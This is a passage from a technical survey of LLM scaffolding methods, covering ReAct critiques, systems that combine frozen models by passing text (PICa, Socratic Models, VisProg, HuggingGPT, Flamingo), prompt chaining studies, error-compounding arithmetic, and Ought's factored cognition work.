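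This weakness is not unique to ReAct and seems to be a limit of few-shot prompting with these models, whatever the format. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score with all its thoughts at the start also fell, from 46.6% to 10.4%, when both examples came from another type of task.

A later version raises a more direct problem for ReAct. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added the comparison with acting alone. On ALFWorld, removing the thoughts raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 27.6% to 34.3% and a newer version of GPT-4 from 26.7% to 70.0%. It lowered Claude Opus from 56.6% to 43.3% and GPT-3.5 Instruct from 50.7% to 44.0%. (The earlier paper had given 44.7% for GPT-3.5 Instruct with ReAct, in which case removing the thoughts would have made almost no difference.)

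The drop for GPT-4 is far too large to be chance, but poor planning may not be the only cause. The scaffold accepted only commands in exactly the right format. GPT-4o solved no games with any prompt because it added explanations that the scaffold could not process. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant scaffold, so that all models would face the same test. They also reported that 40% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's commands immediately after a thought were invalid, as were about 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

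Bhambri and colleagues also tested WebShop, but no prompt got any model above 8%, compared with the 30% to 40% that Yao and colleagues reported for PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues could not obtain the original test questions, so they drew others at random. They suggested that the examples in the prompts matched these questions less well. The scores are too low for the differences between prompts to mean much.

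Yao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their original comparisons still support the claim that PaLM did better with thoughts, which is narrower than the claim usually made for ReAct. The prompts with and without thoughts used the same solved games, so the match between examples and task cannot explain the difference. The gain appeared with all six pairs of examples, and again in WebShop. But they never tried putting all the thoughts at the start, so they did not show that alternation itself helps. They also did not test examples from a different type of task. The one other model they tried, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld games with ReAct, but they did not report how it did without thoughts.

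Later work has found gains in other settings. *SkillGen* (2025) compared prompts with and without a thought before each action on ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks in a text-based world. With GPT-4o-mini, the thoughts helped the agent get further through its tasks but doubled the number of model calls.

### The loop in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use ReAct's loop, but models now learn to write thoughts during training instead of imitating examples in the prompt. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps at every turn and then calls its tools. Unlike PaLM in 2022, it can request several tools at once. The objection about closely matched examples applies less directly to such models because they do not need two solved tasks in the prompt to learn the pattern.

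The Chinese developer MiniMax calls this alternation "interleaved thinking". *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) contrasts it with two alternatives. A model that does all its reasoning before its first action cannot adapt to what it finds, and one whose scaffold deletes its earlier reasoning at each turn cannot build on that reasoning. MiniMax's models keep their earlier reasoning in the context, as ReAct did.

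The strict alternation also wastes time, because the model writes nothing while it waits for a tool. *Second Thought* (2026) has the model reason in parallel during these gaps, in short pieces that the scaffold can interrupt safely. When the observation arrives, the scaffold collects the finished pieces for the model to use in its next turn.

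## Combining frozen models by passing text between them

ReAct's observations, such as sentences from Wikipedia, were already text, but photographs and sounds had to be converted because GPT-3 accepted only text. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups used a second frozen model to put an image or sound into words, which the scaffold then added to the language model's prompt.

### PICa: captions in place of photographs

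Yang, Gan and colleagues at Microsoft tried this in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (2021), with a system called PICa. They tested it on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge to answer. In one example, a captioning model described people with umbrellas in a parking lot as it snowed, and GPT-3 was asked for the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen. It answered "32 degrees" (Fahrenheit), using the mention of snow in the caption and the freezing point of water stored in its weights.

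PICa gave GPT-3 a caption and a list of tags for each photo, along with 16 worked examples, and scored 48.0% on OK-VQA. The best earlier system, trained on the whole OK-VQA training set, scored 39.4%. PICa chose worked examples that resembled the new question and photo, ran several prompts, and kept the answer to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability. With random examples and a single prompt, it scored 43.3%.

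Yang and colleagues also varied the text that replaced the photo.

| Text in place of the photo | Score on OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1 |
| Tags | 44.6 |
| Caption from a model | 46.9 |
| Caption from a model, and tags | 48.0 |
| Caption from one person | 48.7 |
| Captions from five people | 53.3 |

GPT-3 scored 30.1% when given only the question and the worked examples, with no information about the photo. Using captions from five people instead of one raised the score by 4.6 points, so even a human-written caption, on its own, leaves out details that some questions need.

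### Socratic Models and CLIP

In April 2022, Zeng and colleagues proposed a general form of this approach in *Socratic Models*. They defined such a system as a graph in which each node is a frozen model or another tool, and each edge carries text from one node to another. The name refers to the Socratic method of reasoning through dialogue, but the researchers scripted the dialogue in advance. For each task, they decided which model ran when and wrote the prompt templates. (SayCan, by contrast, combined its models by multiplying their probabilities.)

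A node can also be something like a web search. In a cooking demonstration, the prompt told GPT-3 to write "(image)" whenever a picture would explain something better. The scaffold then searched a video of the recipe for a matching frame.

Most of the systems in the paper used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers, u, and the text into another list, v. The match between them is

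similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

CLIP can't generate text, so the scaffold supplies candidate texts and keeps the ones CLIP scores highest. The candidates can come from a ready-made list, such as the names of several hundred kinds of places, or from a language model.

To caption an image, the system uses both kinds of candidate:

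1. CLIP compares the image with fixed lists of image types (photo, cartoon, sketch or painting), numbers of people, places and objects.
2. The scaffold inserts the best matches into a prompt that asks for a short caption.
3. GPT-3 writes 20 captions, with enough randomness that they differ.
4. CLIP scores all 20 against the image, and the scaffold returns the best one.

As an invented example, suppose the image is a photo of a fishing boat tied to a pier under a grey sky. CLIP might pick out "harbour", "boat", "rope" and "no people". From these words, GPT-3 might write "A fishing boat waits at the pier" and "A boat glides home at sunset". Both captions fit the prompt, which doesn't specify the light or whether the boat is moving. CLIP then compares the captions with the photo and should give the sunset caption a lower score. This last step is best-of-n sampling with CLIP as the scoring model.

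### Captions for MS COCO and Concadia

Zeng and colleagues tested the captions on 100 images from MS COCO, a standard set of photos with human-written captions. Each run cost about $150 in GPT-3 fees. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how much a caption's wording overlaps with the human captions and can exceed 100.

| System | Training on COCO captions | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | None | 18.0 |
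| Socratic Models, no examples | None | 44.5 |
| MAGIC | Captions without their images | 56.2 |
| Socratic Models, three examples | None | 76.3 |
| ClipCap | Images with their captions | 152.4 |

The three examples were random captions from the training set, so they gave GPT-3 no information about the new image. They probably raised the score by showing GPT-3 the style of COCO captions. For a picture of bananas, ClipCap wrote "A bunch of bananas sitting on top of a table", while the Socratic system wrote "At the outdoor market, you can find everything from plantains to Japanese bananas". A caption like the second one loses points for its style even if it is accurate.

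The sample was also small, at 100 images. ClipCap scores 152.4 on these images but only 113.1 on the full test set, although Zeng and colleagues described the two sets of scores as comparable. The Socratic system's scores might shift as much on a larger sample.

Concadia, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, has two kinds of text for each image. Descriptions are written for people who can't see the image and cover what is in it, such as a bearded man in a suit. Captions connect the image to the article, for instance by naming the man as Abraham Lincoln. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-3 the article's text and CLIP's list of objects, and skipped the final ranking. The table compares this setup with an earlier system that other researchers had fine-tuned on 77,534 images.

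| System | CIDEr for captions | CIDEr for descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fine-tuned system | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3 with article and CLIP's objects | 38.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-3 with article only | 40.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3 with a human description added | 93.8 | – |

GPT-3 wrote slightly better captions without any information from the image, so combining models can't explain the rise from 11.3 to 38.9, which the paper's introduction presents as a success for the combination. Zeng and colleagues reported the result without the image in an appendix. They suggested that captions may closely follow the wording of their articles, or that GPT-3 may have trained on the same Wikipedia pages, but they tested neither explanation. The image did help with descriptions, but it accounts for only 2.0 of the 5.2 points gained over the earlier system.

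The score of 93.8 suggests that GPT-3 could use visual details well when the text contained them. Some of that increase may come simply from word overlap between a description and a caption of the same image.

### Adding speech to video search

In the MSR-VTT test, a system has to find the right caption for a video. An existing method averaged CLIP's numbers over the video's frames and compared the result with each caption. Zeng and colleagues kept this method and added the soundtrack. A speech recogniser transcribed it, GPT-3 turned the transcript into a short caption, and RoBERTa, a smaller language model, measured how close that caption was to each candidate. The scaffold multiplied the two similarities:

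score = CLIP(candidate, video) × RoBERTa(candidate, GPT-3's caption).

The scaffold ranked a correct caption first for 44.7% of the videos, compared with 40.3% for CLIP alone. It used the soundtrack only if the transcript had at least 100 characters, which was true of 1,007 of the 2,990 videos. On those videos, it ranked a correct caption first 54.9% of the time, compared with 41.5% for CLIP alone. The best fine-tuned system achieved about the same rate as the scaffold's 54.9%, but on the whole test set and without sound.

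This is better evidence for the approach than Concadia, because the soundtrack clearly contributed something. But the comparison method didn't use sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether turning speech into text is the best way to use the soundtrack.

### A day's video as a written log

Zeng and colleagues also used text to answer questions about long videos recorded by a camera worn all day. For each selected frame, CLIP picked the most likely places and objects, GPT-3 generated activities that would fit them, and CLIP selected from those activities. GPT-3 then summarised the frame in a sentence, and the scaffold added the time. This produced a log with entries such as "I am eating a sandwich in a kitchen". The scaffold put the log into a prompt with the user's question, which turned video understanding into reading comprehension.

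Because GPT-3 proposed the activities, the log could include ones missing from standard lists, such as receiving a package. GPT-3's answer to why the wearer had gone to the front porch was that they went to receive a package they had known was coming. The frames could not show that the wearer expected the package, so GPT-3 must have made up that detail.

Other mistakes began with CLIP. In a staircase scene, CLIP listed a hamster and a human leg among the objects, and the hamster was recorded in the log. When asked whom the wearer had interacted with, the system answered "woman, hamster". In a separate demonstration, GPT-3 suggested sounds one might hear on the stairs, and a model that matches sounds with text chose footsteps. The new summary mentioned footsteps and no hamster. But the sound model was less reliable than CLIP, and the other demonstrations did not use it.

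GPT-3 sometimes corrected CLIP's mistakes by ignoring objects that didn't fit the scene. Zeng and colleagues warned that it could also ignore real but unusual ones, such as a purple unicorn at Halloween.

The answers also depended on which frames the system used. Frames taken at regular intervals could miss the moment when someone adds salt to a soup. The system could instead search for frames that matched the question, but a search for "chopping wood" would not find the later campfire that explains why the camera wearer was chopping it. Zeng and colleagues presented these systems as demonstrations and did not measure how often their answers were right.

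### What a description leaves out

The captioning model usually writes its caption before the question is asked, so it can't select details based on the question. Zeng and colleagues noted that their captions rarely included the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or the relative positions of objects.

Captioning models have improved greatly since then, but they still omit things. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025), which searches for images using only written descriptions, checked its descriptions against the labelled objects in MS COCO and found an exact match for 69%. That figure understates what the descriptions contain, because synonyms don't count as matches. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) also found that a range of captioning models lose information, and proposed a way to train them to keep more of it.

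Text also has advantages. Almost any model can exchange it with almost any other, and a developer can replace one model without retraining the rest. A person can also read the logged exchanges to trace where a detail came from.

### VisProg and ViperGPT

Zeng and colleagues wrote a separate script for each kind of task. In *Visual Programming* (2022), Gupta and Kembhavi of the Allen Institute for AI had GPT-3 write a new script for every question or instruction. Their system, VisProg, offered 20 modules, including an object detector, an image generator and GPT-3 as a source of facts. The prompt contained example instructions with matching scripts. Each line of a script called one module and stored its result for later lines.

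To answer whether a small truck is to the left or the right of some people wearing helmets, GPT-3 writes a program without any information about the image. The program locates the people, crops the image to the area on their left, and has a question-answering model check that area for a truck. The modules can pass each other boxes, outlines and whole images, so they don't have to describe the truck's position in words.

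On GQA, a set of multi-step questions, VisProg scored 50.5% by taking a vote over five programs for each question, compared with 47.8% for its question-answering model alone. A single program scored 48.2% with random examples in the prompt and 50.0% with examples the researchers had chosen by hand, so the gain depended a good deal on the examples.

VisProg also displayed the result of each step, so users could see where a program failed and reword their instruction. For image editing, this raised the share of correct results from 59.8% to 66.4%.

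A few months later, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had Codex write ordinary Python, as in PAL and *Code as Policies*. The prompt described the available functions but did not include their code. One question asks how many muffins each child in a picture can have for it to be fair. In simplified form, Codex wrote:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
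```

The detector found eight muffins and two children, and the program returned 4.

ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, the vision-language model that it called for simple questions about parts of an image. (VisProg's tests used only a subset of GQA, so the two systems' scores aren't comparable.)

A program can also pass text from one model to another. For example, one OK-VQA question asks what the live version of a pictured toy does in winter. The best available single model answered "ski". ViperGPT's program identified the toy as a bear, then asked GPT-3 what bears do in winter.

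Surís and colleagues argue that the intermediate values give a fully faithful account of how the system reached its answer. This claim is better founded than a similar claim about ReAct's thoughts would be, because the interpreter computes the answer from those values. However, the values don't explain what happens inside each function call. If the detector had missed one muffin, the program would have returned 3, with no sign of why the detector missed it.

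### HuggingGPT

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, extended the choice of models from a few modules to the library of Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The system handles a request in four stages:

1. A language model breaks the request into tasks and lists which tasks depend on which.
2. For each task, the scaffold finds models of the right type and puts descriptions of the most downloaded ones in a prompt, and the language model chooses one.
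3. The scaffold runs the chosen models, in parallel where possible.
4. The language model writes a reply based on the results.

One request was for a new picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a child in an existing photo. The plan was to detect the pose, then generate the picture from the pose and the text. The pose file did not exist yet during planning, so the language model wrote a placeholder, which the scaffold later replaced with the real file.

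Shen and colleagues describe language as a "generic interface" between models, but in this example it carried only the instructions, and the pose went from one model to the next as a file. In PICa and the video log, everything the language model received about the image had to be expressed in words.

With GPT-3.5 as the language model, human judges found that HuggingGPT resolved 63% of 130 requests. With Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, it resolved only 16%. The system therefore needed a good planner, but the evaluation did not test the language models without the scaffold, so it did not show how much the library of other models added. Shen and colleagues noted that the repeated calls made the system slow, that model descriptions used up the context, and that the program could fail when the language model did not follow its instructions.

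### Flamingo and joint training

The main alternative is to train a connection between the models, so information about an image doesn't have to be put into words. A prominent example is *Flamingo* (2022), which DeepMind published in the same month as *Socratic Models*. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues kept a vision model and a language model frozen and trained new layers to connect them. The largest version had 80 billion weights, 70 billion of them in the language model, Chinchilla.

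The vision model turns an image into a grid of numerical features, and a trained network condenses these into 64 vectors. New layers, placed between Chinchilla's existing ones, let it use these vectors to predict the next token. Each new layer multiplies its output by tanh(α) before adding it to Chinchilla's calculation. Training starts with α at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so the system initially behaves exactly like Chinchilla alone. The image begins to influence the text as training changes α.

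This took far more data than writing a prompt. Alayrac and colleagues used images and text from about 43 million web pages, about two billion other images with text, and 27 million short videos. The table compares the results on OK-VQA.

| System | How the image reached the language model | Examples in the prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICa | Captions and tags | 16 | 48.0 |
| ViperGPT | Results of function calls | Examples of code only | 51.9 |
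| Flamingo | Trained layers | Two, without images | 50.6 |
| Flamingo | Trained layers | 32 | 57.8 |

Surís and colleagues reported that ViperGPT beat Flamingo, which is true of Flamingo without example images, but Flamingo with 32 examples was well ahead. On MS COCO, Flamingo reached a CIDEr score of 84.3 without example images and 113.8 with 32, compared with 44.5 and 76.3 for Socratic Models, though the test images differed. Flamingo's language model was less than half the size of GPT-3.

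A trained connection doesn't guarantee good results. Yang and colleagues compared PICa with an earlier system of this kind, which scored only 12.6% on OK-VQA with a language model of 7 billion weights. Training more of the system can also make results worse. When Alayrac and colleagues trained the language model along with the new layers in the smallest Flamingo, the overall score fell from 70.7 to 62.7. They concluded that the language model was forgetting what it had learned from text.

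Developers have since found that a model can learn from text and images together while losing little language ability. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), adding images to a fixed amount of training text barely changed how well a model predicted text. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that jointly trained models scored 0.1 to 0.6 points lower on average than text-only models trained on the same amount of text. With the same amount of computing, the text-only models scored 0.5 to 3.9 points higher, because 30% of the joint models' training sequences had gone to images.

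Multimodal models still don't always combine their skills well. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) tested a range of open models on tasks that need both a visual skill and a textual one. Every model did better when a scaffold split the task into two calls to the same model than when the model had to do everything in one call.

### Captions in place of video

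Composition is still commonly used for long videos because a model can take in only a limited number of frames at once. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of answering 628 multiple-choice questions about 61 old films. In one, which followed Socratic Models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a caption for each clip of about a minute, and a language model answered from the captions alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%.

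| Input | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25.2 | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| Transcript of the dialogue | 39.2 | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| 256 still frames | 34.2 | Not tested | 39.3 |
| Captions of frames, without sound | 36.8 | 35.0 | 46.0 |
| Captions of clips, with sound | 48.1 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Full video with sound | Not tested | Not tested | 61.1 |

For Gemini, the difference between the captions and the full video is within the margin of error. The captions did far better than the still frames, but they also covered much more of each film, and the best ones included the sound. People who watched a sample of the films answered 82% of the questions correctly.

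The captions worked best when the prompt contained all of them. The scaffold's score fell from 58.9% to 30.3% when it instead had Gemini search them for relevant passages. The captions also carried over some of Gemini's prior knowledge. Bamman and colleagues found that Claude, working from Gemini's captions, tended to do better on films that Gemini could answer questions about without watching.

*Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar result for videos of social situations, where answers based on captions scored within about one percentage point of answers based on the video. A system can write the captions once and reuse them for any number of questions instead of processing the video each time. As with Concadia, though, some answers don't depend on the video, since fine-tuning a model on only the questions and answers also raised its score considerably.

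Researchers also use the method as a baseline. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial awareness in first-person videos, includes a "Socratic Model" in which GPT-5.2 captions the video and then answers from the caption. For still images, *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gave captions to a text-only reasoning model with 8 billion weights. The model answered more than 75% of the questions correctly when a large vision model wrote the captions. The paper nevertheless advises against replacing images with captions in training, because a model's vision component can't improve without receiving images.

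VisProg's approach is also still in use. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-3 to write the programs. It then uses the programs that run successfully as training data, whereas Gupta and Kembhavi left every model frozen.

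## Splitting one task into a chain of prompts

*AI Chains* (Wu et al., October 2021) splits a task into parts and calls the same frozen model with a separate prompt for each part.

The researchers hoped that chains would help with three weaknesses of language models. Models did badly on tasks that took several steps of reasoning. They also struggled to write long texts, because a model builds on what it has already written, so mistakes accumulate and the text tends to repeat itself. And small changes in the wording of a prompt could change the result a great deal. All three problems should be smaller when each call has a short prompt and a narrow task.

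To find out which jobs a single call could do, Wu and colleagues collected 73 demonstrations of GPT-3 and similar models and sorted them into eight operations.

| Operation | What the model does | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Assigns the input to a category, such as answerable or not | 6 |
| Factual query | Supplies a fact, such as the population of a state | 11 |
| Generation | Writes something new, such as a two-sentence horror story | 8 |
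| Ideation | Lists ideas or examples | 8 |
| Information extraction | Picks out details, such as airport codes | 9 |
| Rewriting | Changes the form of a text, for example from first to third person | 26 |
| Split points | Turns a passage into a list of points | 1 |
| Compose points | Merges a list of points into a passage | 4 |

Only five of the 73 demonstrations split or merged points. Those operations matter much more in a chain, where other calls can process the separate points.

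The idea came from crowdsourcing, where people posting work online divide a complicated job into small tasks for different workers. For example, a text-editing workflow called Find-Fix-Verify has some workers find problems, others fix them, and others check the fixes. Crowdsourced jobs are divided because workers have limited time and attention, whereas Wu and colleagues divided jobs to work around the model's weaknesses. They made the steps smaller than those given to crowd workers because a model could do fewer things reliably than a person. Crowdsourcing had also shown that an early error can spoil later steps.

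### Feedback for Alex

In the paper's main example, the task is to rewrite a blunt review of a presentation as a friendly paragraph with one to three concrete suggestions for each problem. The review lists three problems: Alex puts too much text on his slides, wanders between topics without a clear structure, and does not engage his audience. With a single prompt, the model wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for some of the problems.

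The chain had three steps:

1. The model lists the problems in the review, and the scaffold cuts the list into separate items.
2. The scaffold calls the model once for each problem. For too much text, the model suggests more graphics and bullet points.
3. The scaffold puts the problems and suggestions into a final prompt, and the model combines them into a friendly paragraph.

This takes five calls instead of one. Each prompt in the second step contains only one problem, so the suggestions for one can't influence those for another. The final prompt leaves out the original review, so the paragraph can't include anything the first step missed.

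Users could edit the prompts and the results of each step, or rearrange the steps. They could also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, separately for each step. In the flashcard task described below, some people raised it for brainstorming and lowered it for translation.

### Twenty people and two interfaces

Wu and colleagues compared the chain with an ordinary text box in a study of 20 people at a large software company. The participants included designers, linguists and data analysts, but no machine-learning specialists. Half rewrote the review of Alex's presentation, and half made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Each person did their task once with each interface, and the order varied. Both interfaces used the same model, a version of LaMDA that was not designed for dialogue.

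Two judges who had not taken part compared each person's two results without knowing which interface had produced them. One judge preferred the chained result in 17 of the 20 pairs (85%) and the other in 16 (80%), which the paper summarises as about 82%. If the interface made no difference, a judge would prefer the chained result in 16 or more pairs less than 1% of the time.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the system at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. They rated the system's help in thinking through the task at 6.0 with the chain and 3.6 with the text box. They also found the chain more transparent. But nine said chains were more complex and harder to learn, and three preferred the text box for trying things out.

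The study tested people working with a model, so it can't show how well the model would have done in a chain alone. When people edited text in the chain, 77% of their edits refined what was already there, compared with 41% in the text box, where they more often discarded the output. People making flashcards often removed irrelevant topics before the next step could use them. The researchers had also built a sensible plan for the task into the chain. With the text box, four of the ten people making flashcards used the model only as a translator and thought up the English sentences themselves. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from showing people what the model could do. Still, the model was identical in both conditions, so it could be more useful than people's results with the text box suggested.

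In a smaller test in the same paper, without the participants, the chain had to correct faulty chart specifications by describing each one in plain English, identifying the design rule it broke, and rewriting it. The chain identified the broken rule in all five test cases and produced a useful correction in two. With a single prompt, the model reasoned correctly about one case at most. This tests the chain more directly, but it covers only five cases, and one of the researchers graded them.

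### PromptChainer

Most people in the study used a chain that the researchers had designed. Five months later, *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presented a visual editor in which people could build their own. Users connected boxes, each of which called the model, ran ordinary code or contacted a service such as YouTube.

The researchers developed the editor over three months with two software engineers and three designers. These pilot users struggled to work out what the model could do and to fit the steps together. A model's output has no fixed format, so someone has to convert it for the next step, for example by splitting a numbered list into separate items. A small edit to a prompt could also change the output from short phrases to a numbered list and break the rest of the chain. A poor early output could cause errors in every later step. The editor therefore let users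 test each box separately, view the result of every step, and correct a result before passing it on.

Four other people then built chains, with an average of 5.5 boxes. One person's chain wrote a story by first making an outline, then expanding each point into a paragraph in a separate call. The main character, Morris, was supposed to hate eating flies, and the story began that way, but its last sentence implied that he liked them. Each paragraph's prompt left out the other paragraphs, so the model could not keep them consistent. The researchers did not score the quality of the finished chains.

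### How errors compound

Suppose a chain has n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If the steps succeed or fail independently, and the result is right only when every step is right, then

P(success) = pⁿ.

If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The chain is still worth using if a single call would do the whole task correctly less often than that.

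A check after each step can help. Suppose it catches a share c of the failures, and the scaffold then retries the step once, with probability r of success. The step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, be caught and succeed at the second:

p′ = p + (1 − p) · c · r.

If the check catches 80% of failures and a retry is as reliable as a first attempt, the probability that a step succeeds rises from 0.95 to p′ = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. The probability that ten such steps all succeed is then 0.988¹⁰, or about 89%.

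This calculation assumes that the check never rejects a correct result and that a retry is independent of the first attempt. The second assumption is often doubtful, because a model that has misread a prompt once may well misread it again. If retries succeed only half the time, the chain's success rate is 74%. If the model always repeats its mistake, retrying doesn't help and the rate is still 60%.

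The formula can also underestimate how often a chain succeeds. If one document in 20 is so confusing that every step fails on it, and every step succeeds on the rest, then each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole chain. Some tasks tolerate errors. One weak suggestion for Alex does not ruin the paragraph, and a later step or a person may correct it. But a step that succeeds 95% of the time on clean inputs may do worse in a chain, where its input is the model's own imperfect output.

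The research group EleutherAI measured how GPT-3's accuracy fell on longer problems when nobody corrected its steps. One task was to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) · 7) · 6. The model either gave the answer directly or simplified the expression one operation at a time, all in a single call. In the other task, each function depended on two values of a simpler function, and the scaffold made separate calls to find the needed values and combine them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

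| Depth | Expressions, direct | Expressions, step by step | Functions, direct | Functions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Splitting the problem helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as depth increased. The results for functions roughly fit the formula. A depth-two function needs two depth-one values, and the chance of getting both right is 0.22², or about 5%, close to the measured 5.7%. For depth three, the same reasoning gives 0.3%, compared with a measured 0.9%. The failures were probably not fully independent, partly because some functions used the same value twice.

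EleutherAI also tested whether the model had benefited only from the extra computation of a longer text. Padding the direct prompts with blank tokens to the same length slightly lowered the scores, so the written steps themselves must have helped. But on harder word problems with five options, GPT-3 scored only 21% to 22% even when the examples included worked solutions. This was barely better than guessing, probably because the individual steps were still too difficult.

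Voting can reduce errors much further than a single retry. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has only one wrong competitor, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.95 and a lead of two votes, each step would succeed 99.7% of the time, so a ten-step chain would succeed about 97% of the time.

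The MAKER system used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made them all without an error. Reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution in one go almost always failed beyond five or six discs. MAKER also discarded badly formatted answers, since a formatting mistake can indicate a reasoning mistake.

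Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Otherwise, extra votes make a wrong answer more likely to win. The puzzle also suited the method unusually well, because it divides naturally into moves and it is easy to check whether two answers match. For an essay or a research question, someone has to decide what the steps are, and two good answers may be worded very differently.

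### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, had a different reason for splitting tasks. It wanted people to be able to supervise reasoning too long or difficult for any one of them to check in full. Ought (2018) used the term factored cognition for dividing the work on a hard question into small pieces that people could supervise without knowing the whole task.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is too little time to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. However, the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy can delegate to 100 more, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of copies could and couldn't solve.

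A trained model could replace the copies. Researchers would record how people do the small tasks, train a model to imitate them, and then apply the model repeatedly. This is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Ought (2020) tested the supervision part with people instead of models. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

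When judges saw only the claims, they did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. This result is flattering because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and other rules gave accuracies as low as 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and many steps were still complicated enough to confuse them.

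Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a related approach on whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they had GPT-3 summarise short sections of a book, then summarise groups of those summaries, and repeat this until one summary covered the book. They fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and comparisons, as OpenAI also did for WebGPT. People judged each summary only against the text it was based on, because having them read the whole book would have made each piece of training data cost more than 50 times as much.

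For the test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from one to seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and over 15% scored five, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. The ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any single level of the process, because errors from each level accumulated.

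### Iterated Decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described how Ought later used chains to answer questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple chain, runs it on papers with known answers, finds the step that causes the errors, improves it, and repeats the process. Ought built software to display every call, which made the faulty step easier to find.

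The starting point was already a chain of two steps. A small model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper, and a GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, answered from that paragraph. Reppert and colleagues improved this chain on three tasks and measured accuracy on held-out papers. It rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for reporting how well participants kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing papers from the QASPER dataset.

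Most of the mistakes on the second task were false statements that the paper did not contain the answer. In all 51 of these cases, the first step had picked a paragraph without the answer. The new version had text-davinci-002 read every paragraph and measured how likely the model was to reply that the answer was not mentioned. Paragraphs for which this reply was unlikely went on to the next step.

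The table shows the percentage of correct answers after different changes.

| Version | Keeping to treatment | QASPER |
|---|---|---|
| Original two steps | 53 | 38 |
| Better choice of paragraphs | 61 | 55 |
| The same, with an extra step to discard paragraphs | 54 | 53 |
| Better choice of paragraphs, with worked examples in the answering prompt | 70 | 69 |

About half the gain came from choosing better paragraphs. The rest came from worked examples, which would improve many prompts, chained or not. Adding a step to discard unnecessary paragraphs lowered both scores, so lengthening the chain did not always help.

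The placebo task shows why it is useful to compare a chain with a simple program. The final chain correctly identified whether a trial had used a placebo in 98% of 48 cases, up from 71%, but a program that only searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94%. The chain was much better at describing the placebo, scoring 65% to the program's 10%, though this test covered only 20 trials.

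Reppert and colleagues expected that models trained on final results would eventually outperform chains of prompts unless better tools made chains easier to build. They wanted chains to stay competitive because people can check each step.

### Tasks that lose something when split

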